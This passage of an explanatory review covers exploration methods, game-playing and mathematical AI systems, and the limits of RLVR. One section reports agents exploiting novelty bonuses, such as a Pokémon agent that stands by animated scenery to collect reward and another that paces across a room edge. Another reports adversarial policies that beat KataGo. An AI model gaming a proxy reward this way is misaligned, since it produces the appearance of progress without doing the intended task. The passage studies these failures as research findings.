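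RND rarely finished the level, though. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The player must get through the last two doors to finish, so it has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening those easier doors earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

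### Go back first, then explore

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) blame poor exploration on two faults in earlier methods. In detachment, an agent partly explores one area, moves to another, and forgets how to get back to the first. In derailment, the random actions meant for exploring stop the agent from reaching the place where exploring would be useful.

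The 20-choice game shows how serious derailment can be. Suppose an agent has learned the first 19 choices and only needs to learn the last. If it acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it gets each known choice wrong 5 per cent of the time and reaches the last one in about 38 per cent of attempts. If it acts at random half the time, it reaches the last choice in only 0.4 per cent of attempts. With 200 known choices instead of 19, even an agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time would reach the last one less than once in 28,000 attempts.

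Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. Keep an archive of states the agent has reached, grouped into cells of similar states.
2. Pick a state from the archive, favouring promising cells.
3. Return to it without exploring on the way, usually by reloading a saved state of the game.
4. Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
5. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to an old cell, replace the old route.

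The program forms cells without knowing anything about a particular game by shrinking each screen to a tiny greyscale picture, so that similar screens look identical. The search produces a fixed list of actions, which would fail as soon as anything in the game changed. A second phase therefore trains a policy to imitate the best lists, with no need for a human demonstrator, while the game varies at random.

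The next table gives average scores on Montezuma's Revenge.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN, occasional random actions (2015) | 0 |
| Pseudo-count bonus (2016) | 3,700 |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm, no bonus (2018) | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting what comes next (2018) | 400 |
| PPO with the RND bonus (2018) | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, no knowledge of the game (2021) | 43,791 |
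| Go-Explore, cells defined by position and items held (2021) | over 1.7 million |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |

Part of the rise in scores comes from more training. DQN had 200 million frames, the RND agents had about 2 billion and Go-Explore had 30 billion, though Ecoffet and colleagues argue that many of the older algorithms had already stopped improving. Go-Explore also returned to earlier states by reloading saved games. A robot in a kitchen cannot do that, but Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained policy to return to those states.

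The researchers told the higher-scoring version of Go-Explore which differences between states matter, namely where the player is and what it is carrying. Experience doesn't explain the difference between the two versions' scores. An earlier count-based agent with the same information scored only 12,240, so the information helped much more when the agent could also return reliably to what it had found.

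An experiment with a simulated robot arm gave a similar result. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and earned a reward only when the object was in the right place. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. In the preprint of the same paper, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) also tried a count-based bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore. It found no reward either, despite using 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search, because the arm never learned to grasp the object reliably. Policies trained on Go-Explore's discoveries succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

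### When getting closer means going the wrong way

Designers could avoid sparse rewards by rewarding partial progress. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives more reward as its straight-line distance to a refrigerator shrinks. If a wall is in between, the robot walks up to the wall and stays there, because every route around it begins by moving away from the refrigerator. This is a deceptive reward, meaning that steadily increasing it leads the robot away from the best solution.

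Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested what happens if the search ignores the goal altogether. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. In one version, the networks whose robots finished nearest to the exit produced the next generation. In the other, called novelty search, each robot's score was

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert,$$

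where $x$ is the place it finished and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest places where other robots, past or present, had finished. A robot scored well by ending up somewhere unusual.

In the harder of their mazes, the search for the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while the search for novelty succeeded in 39. Robots rewarded for getting closer to the exit got stuck in dead ends. Under novelty search, a dead end stopped earning a reward once a few robots had been there, and robots could reach new places only by steering better. The researchers still checked whether any robot had reached the exit, but they no longer ranked failed attempts by how near they came to it.

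Novelty search does not reward improving a solution it has already found. Quality-diversity search does, by keeping the best solution found of each of many kinds. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015). The designer chooses a few traits and divides their possible values into a grid. The program picks a solution from the grid at random, changes it slightly, and measures the traits and quality of the result. The new solution goes into the cell for its traits if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. A poor solution of an unusual kind survives because it competes only with others like it.

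In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used the MAP-Elites algorithm to collect about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. When they damaged the robot, it tried a few of these gaits and, within two minutes, usually found one that worked. A search for the single fastest gait would have discarded most of them.

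Go-Explore keeps an archive much like the one in MAP-Elites, except that Go-Explore's cells usually stand for places the agent has reached instead of styles of behaviour. AlphaEvolve's database of earlier programs also draws on MAP-Elites.

Odd solutions are worth keeping because some of them are stepping stones, intermediate results that lead to something better without resembling it. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, Stanley got a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. Someone trying to breed a car by choosing the pictures that looked most like one would probably have discarded the face. POET's agents similarly learned to cross difficult terrain by first learning to cross other terrains.

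### Exploiting the bonus

A novelty bonus is still a proxy reward. Designers want useful discoveries, but they reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens or making wrong predictions, and it can do either without discovering anything.

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game in which the player explores a large map and battles with captured creatures. The agent received a bonus for screens that differed enough from those it had already seen. It stopped travelling and stood in a spot with animated water, flowers and moving characters, where the picture kept changing enough to count as new. Raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more to earn the bonus, fixed this. But with a higher threshold, the agent can also miss the bonus for a small change, such as a new item in a menu, that may matter far more than animated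 scenery.

Whidden later worked on the agent in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025). The agent completed the first several hours of the game, passing through two cities and a maze-like cave and beating the first gym leader. When the team removed or changed parts of the reward, they found further weaknesses in its design.

The comparison in Burda and colleagues includes an unplanned equivalent of the noisy television. Their version of the Atari games sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room can't know whether its next step will take it into the next room. One agent, whose bonus depended on errors in predicting what comes next, ended up walking back and forth across such an edge. It scored 400, while an agent with no bonus scored 2,497. The filter that removes moving leaves might not have helped, because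 the agent's own actions affect which room it is in.

RND avoided that trap but had a milder problem. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments keep looking new to the agent because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in its experience.

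A better bonus would pay only for what the agent learns. Take one coin that is known to be fair, and another that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first flip of each is equally surprising. But the flip of the fair coin teaches nothing, while the flip of the trick coin settles what kind of coin it is. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, express the difference as

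$$\mathbb{E}[\text{surprise}] = \underbrace{I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)}_{\text{information gained}} + \underbrace{H(s_t\mid h_t,\theta)}_{\text{noise}},$$

where $s_t$ is the new observation, $h_t$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the unknown rules of the environment. The fair coin gives 0 bits of information and 1 bit of noise on every flip, for ever. The trick coin gives 1 bit of information and no noise on the first flip, and nothing afterwards.

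Researchers have known since the early 1990s that they could reward learning progress, the improvement in a model's predictions after it learns from an observation. But measuring this progress normally requires retraining the model after every step, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no practical way to measure it.

Elmoznino and colleagues try to avoid the retraining with in-context learning, the ability of a trained sequence model to adapt to whatever is in its context without any change to its parameters. They ask how well the model predicts later observations when it can see observation $s_t$, and how well when $s_t$ is masked:

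$$i_t=\sum_{t'>t}\bigl[\log p(s_{t'}\mid \text{history})-\log p(s_{t'}\mid \text{history without } s_t)\bigr].$$

An observation that makes later ones easier to predict earns a bonus, and pure noise earns none.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that a bonus for observations that improve an agent's predictions is a biased measure of what the agent learns about the rules. Seeing where a character stands in a game helps to predict the next screen, even for an agent that already knows every rule, so the agent would earn a bonus without learning anything general. No bonus built from a finite number of such predictions is unbiased in every environment. The method works when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses among separate experiments. The bonus then approaches the true information gain as the series of experiments gets longer, and Elmoznino and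 colleagues report that agents trained this way explored optimally in controlled tests.

### Which novelties are worth having?

Even with a perfect measure of learning, a system would have too much to learn. Novelty search did well in a closed maze, where the walls limited how many useless places a robot could explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could wander into empty space, and novelty search lost its advantage and rarely found the exit. MAP-Elites has a related problem, because a grid with 10 traits and 10 values for each has 10 billion cells, most of which may hold nothing anyone wants.

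Hughes and colleagues say the main problem in the history of the field has been deciding what is worth pursuing. A system exploring all of mathematics could keep proving new, learnable theorems that no mathematician cares about, and one that designs proteins could fill its archive with useless designs. Their answer, as in OMNI-EPIC, is to let a language model judge which results are worth pursuing. The model can also suggest sensible variations on an idea.

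*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) compares three systems of this kind. In ELLM, a language model reads a description of the current state and suggests goals, and the agent earns a reward when its behavior matches a suggestion. In OMNI, the predecessor of OMNI-EPIC, a language model proposes interesting tasks based on what the agent can and can't yet do. Both need people to write code that translates between the environment and the language model.

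CODE-SHARP has a language model write each skill as a short reward program. The program contains a test for success and a list of conditions, each linked to an earlier skill. For "craft a stone pickaxe", the test is whether the agent has one. If the agent has no stone, the program passes control to the skill "mine stone", which may pass it on to "craft a wooden pickaxe". The agent earns a reward at each stage, so it only has to learn the last new step. This breaks a long sequence, like the one in the 20-choice game, into pieces short enough to find by chance.

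A language model also judges whether each proposed skill is correct, feasible and new. A copy of the agent then trains on each skill that passes. The skill enters the archive only if the copy's success rate on it rises by at least five percentage points.

Bornemann and colleagues tested the systems on Craftax-Classic, a simpler relative of the game that DiCode used, and on AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. People had defined 22 achievements for the first and 98 for the second. The table shows success rates across these achievements, in per cent.

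| System | Craftax-Classic, median | Craftax-Classic, mean | AI2-THOR, median | AI2-THOR, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | 8.1 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| OMNI | 15.8 | 39.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| CODE-SHARP with every step listed in advance | 38.9 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 44.0 |
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 56.1 |

The gap looks larger in the medians than in the means because the simpler systems do well on easy achievements but almost never manage the hard ones. CODE-SHARP's agent crafted iron tools more than 94 per cent of the time, but found diamonds in only 16 per cent of attempts. The third row shows how much performance depends on choosing the next step based on the current state.

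CODE-SHARP built up about 90 skills in a longer run on the full game, with a rule that kept the agent's health above a minimum. A language model then wrote plans that combined these skills to carry out four difficult tasks. The agent scored 50.5, about the same as an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then fine-tuned on each task, which scored 47.9. A language model that played the game directly scored 6.7, even though it could read the source code.

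People chose the achievements and the tasks, so these results show that a language model can steer a search towards things people already consider worthwhile. They are weaker evidence that it can lead to something nobody has thought of. CODE-SHARP needs the game's source code, or at least a description of its starting state, and when that information is limited, its performance depends heavily on what the language model learned in training. A model that judges by what it learned from human writing might also reject a stepping stone that looks worthless to people, as the alien's face would have looked to someone trying to breed a car.

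Still, some of the skills surprised the researchers. In the game's dark mines, CODE-SHARP created a skill for walking to the edge of the lit area, and then another for placing a torch there. Each torch moved the edge further out, so an agent that repeated the two skills explored the mine, although exploring wasn't part of either skill's definition.

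## How have AI systems surpassed human experts so far?

Go-Explore beat the human world record at Montezuma's Revenge, but few people have studied that game closely. The board game Go is a harder test because professionals have refined their play for centuries. They still learned new moves from AlphaGo, the first program to beat the best of them.

### Go, with and without human games

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, and it learned to predict the human move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved it through self-play, rewarding it only for winning, and the improved version beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. They used its games to train another network to estimate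 who will win from a given position.

During a match, AlphaGo looks ahead from the current position. At each step of the search it tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is how well the move has turned out so far in the search, $P$ is the probability that a human would play it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. The second term is an exploration bonus that favours human-looking moves but shrinks as the search tries them. If one move has a human probability of 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000, the search must try the likely move 999 times before its bonus falls to that of the unlikely one.

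DeepMind's team reported that AlphaGo had estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play Move 37. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver recalls that some thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by 4–1. Human games had helped to guide its search, but the search still selected a move that a human was very unlikely to play.

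AlphaGo Zero had no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it only the rules and started it from random play. For each position, a single network produces move probabilities $p$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations then produces better probabilities, $\pi$, and the program chooses its move from those. When the game ends with result $z$ (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

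$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The second term has the same form as the loss for imitating human text, except that the network imitates its own search instead of a person. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to imitate. Random noise in the probabilities at the start of each search gives unlikely moves a chance.

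After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves in human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The result is direct evidence that predicting experts' moves well is different from playing well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, though, because the human collection held only about 160,000 games, while self-play could always produce more.

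### Poker and Diplomacy

Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, poker players have to act without seeing their opponents' cards, and many experts thought this would keep humans ahead of programs for years. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. It won even though the professionals received a log at the end of each day of every hand it had held, which poker players don't normally get.

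*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that learned its basic strategy without a neural network or human games, although Dharna and colleagues call it a neural-network agent. Libratus played a simplified version of poker against itself. At each decision it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, called regret, and it played the alternatives with the most regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies produced this way approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. During its match against professionals, Libratus recalculated its play in more detail for the hand in progress. Overnight it worked out replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used but its simplified game had left out.

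The discovery that impressed the professionals most was the overbet. With \$100 in the pot, people usually bet between \$25 and \$100, whereas Libratus sometimes bet around \$10,000. Some simple algebra shows why that can make sense. Suppose the pot holds $P$, a player bets $b$, and no more cards are to come. An opponent who calls risks $b$ to win $P+b$, so calling breaks even if the probability of a bluff is

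$$\frac{b}{P+2b}.$$

A poker player who bets the size of the pot can be bluffing one third of the time and still leave the opponent with no profitable reply. For a bet of \$10,000 into a \$100 pot, the share rises to 49.8 per cent. Noam Brown, who led the poker AI project, thinks strong players had ignored huge bets because weak players also make them, for no good reason. High-stakes players now use these overbets much more.

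Diplomacy has seven players, who command European powers before the First World War and reveal their orders simultaneously. In the "gunboat" version they can't talk, so they have to guess from one another's moves who will cooperate. A program that had only ever played copies of itself might develop conventions that people don't share. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore trained a model $\tau$ to imitate human players and had their agent, Diplodocus, look for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

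$$\mathbb{E}[u]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau),$$

where $u$ is the score in the game, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy departs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus finished first and third in the ratings.

Even with that penalty, Diplodocus found strategies that experienced players avoid. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a related system, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, with a navy. This left the border with France weakly defended, but most French players didn't attack, because a German fleet was no threat to them. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland and later took it back. These strategies work well on average against people who react in typical ways, but that doesn't mean they would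 work against any opponent. Zijlstra has adopted some of the program's ideas but not its German opening, which he finds too risky.

### Searching for programs

Outside games, someone has to supply the equivalent of the rules. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a person writes a scoring function and a program with one short function left to improve. The system repeatedly takes a few high-scoring versions of that function from its database, shows them to a language model in order of score, and prompts it to write another. It runs each new version, discards those that crash or break the rules, and stores the rest with their scores. The database is divided into separate populations, and the system periodically replaces the worst ones with copies of programs from the best.

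*Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) reports a new result on the cap set problem, found by a system called FunSearch. The problem is to choose as many points as possible, from all those whose $n$ coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, so that no three lie on a line. Three distinct points lie on a line if their sum in every coordinate is a multiple of 3. With $n=4$ this is the card game Set, where at most 20 of the 81 cards can lie on the table without containing a valid set. With $n=8$ there are 6,561 points, and the largest collection previously known had 496. FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. A computer can check that collection in 130,816 steps, one for each pair of points, by working out the third point on the pair's line and confirming that it is not in the collection.

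FunSearch's language model had learned from human text and code, but no text contained this answer. Most of the model's proposals were useless, and FunSearch needed millions of them. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger models and often needs only thousands. AlphaEvolve edits whole files, sometimes hundreds of lines long, while FunSearch changed one function of 10 or 20 lines. It can also run easy tests first so that bad candidates don't use up hours of computing.

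AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses 49 multiplications, and Novikov and colleagues report one that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found this one. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

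### Proofs that a computer can check

A scoring function suits problems where the goal is to find the largest or smallest of something. In most mathematics, the goal is to determine whether a statement is true, and the usual automatic verifier for that is Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is likely to be noticed.

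AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, treats proving a statement in Lean as a game. Each move is one step of a proof, after which Lean returns what remains to be proved. The system wins when nothing remains. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes using a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then trained on the proofs and disproofs it found. A mistranslated problem could still be useful, since it usually gave the system a statement to prove or disprove. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on them before trying the original again.

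At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. This was not a superhuman result, because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took up to three days.

Two years later, Epoch AI was testing models on problems that nobody had solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 such problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them for their importance and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with \$300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, and must produce a proof or disproof that passes a Lean checker. Of the five models that Epoch AI tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6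 Astra solved any. It disproved one conjecture for \$218 and proved another for \$247.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | \$47 to \$271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | \$154 to \$249 |
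| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | \$617 |

The attempts cost over \$220,000 in total, so nearly all the money was spent on failures. But requiring proofs in Lean probably makes the scores understate the quality of the mathematics. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026 took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

These results were soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by a single release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about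 as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Confidence in these results depends largely on whether they have Lean proofs. About 42 per cent of the main ones do, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but thinks some unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. As of late November, nobody had verified the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, according to 72news.ru (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report.

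Even a valid Lean proof may not prove what the accompanying paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a check of OpenAI's September solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments, though Hansen thinks the code solves the problem.

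The most thoroughly checked example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with the company's Claude model and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

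Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge began the claimed proof with a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for the step that fails for whole numbers, while Claude worked out crucial later parts. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. According to Scientific American, experts have complained that two of the results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster,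 have also accused OpenAI of using their work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denies the accusation.

### Could people learn from the discoveries?

Go offers the best evidence that AI systems can surpass human experts. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The professionals' moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and those new moves became better.

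Hughes and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that people who learn from AlphaGo win more often against it, but the study measured moves in games between people. A Go program graded those moves, so players who memorised a program's openings would have scored higher even without understanding them.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's chess to test more directly whether human experts can learn from AI. They looked for patterns of activity in its network that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if example positions could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero, and if it was harder to express in terms of human games than in terms of AlphaZero's own. Four grandmasters solved puzzles illustrating these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried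 new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles, but with four players and no comparison group, some of the gain may have come from practice.

The mathematical results vary more in how well people can understand and build on them. FunSearch produces short, readable programs, and its developers used a symmetry they noticed in one of them to find a better construction. Quanta Magazine describes an AI result on an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before, and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. But Alpöge says a written version of the Riemann proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, and in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human yet fully understands it.

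### Gaps in superhuman play

A program can be far better than any person on average and still lose to a weak player that exploits its flaws. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, a free program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did. The opponent was rewarded for winning and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat it.

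To beat KataGo, a player lets it surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo's stones have formed. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

Self-play helps to explain why Go programs misjudge rings of stones. If both sides misjudge them, neither learns to attack them, so the mistake rarely loses a game. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on positions that contain rings, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Each gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against every defended program, usually with another version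 of the ring.

### What the successes have in common

| System | Human data | Fixed goal | What it explored | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions | Win at Go | Moves, in self-play and search | Rules of the game |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Win at Go | Moves, in self-play and search | Rules of the game |
| Libratus | None for its basic strategy | Win chips | Betting strategies | Rules of the game |
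| Diplodocus | Human games, as a restraint | High score | Orders to armies and fleets | Rules of the game |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Text and code, through the language model | High score on a stated problem | Programs | Scoring function |
| AlphaProof (not superhuman) | A million problems, existing proofs | Prove or disprove a statement | Steps of a proof | Lean |
| Astra on Erdős problems | Text, and a library of papers | Prove or disprove a statement | Whole arguments | Lean |
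| Claude with Alpöge | Text, and a mathematician's plan | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Parts of an argument | Lean |

These systems used anywhere from no human data to much of the mathematical literature, so the amount of human data doesn't explain their successes. They all tried things whose value nobody knew, and all had a verifier that could judge an attempt without being given the answer. Mathematicians have the least trust in OpenAI's unformalised proofs, which lack an automatic check.

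People also chose almost all of the goals, but that may be changing. Anthropic describes an earlier Claude result about the Riemann zeta function as an unintended by-product of a request about the Riemann hypothesis. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suspect that the model generated them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

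## Does reinforcement learning give language models abilities they did not already have?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on its own graded attempts, greatly raises its scores in mathematics and programming. Perhaps the model explores and finds methods it didn't have before, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Or perhaps the base model could already produce the solutions, though rarely, and RLVR only makes them more likely. In that case, the text the base model was trained on limits what RLVR can achieve.

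### Counting rare successes

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what the base model can do when it has many tries. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
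|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

So a model that fails 99 times in 100 will still usually solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain a correct one. With one correct answer in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50 per cent.

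### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$.

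The next table follows a 7-billion-parameter model as training continues. The scores are percentages on olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

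Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, which gives it a pass@256 of over 99 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered just two problems.

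Yue et al. (2025) conclude that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, increased the share of problems a small model solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k), and did so at every k tested. The small model's size therefore wasn't what had held it back.

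Other findings suggest that base models have more ability than their outputs show. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RLVR can work with a single problem, which can hardly teach a model much mathematics. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites work in which even spurious rewards produced notable gains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors internally and found that RLVR had changed their outputs without reshaping those representations.

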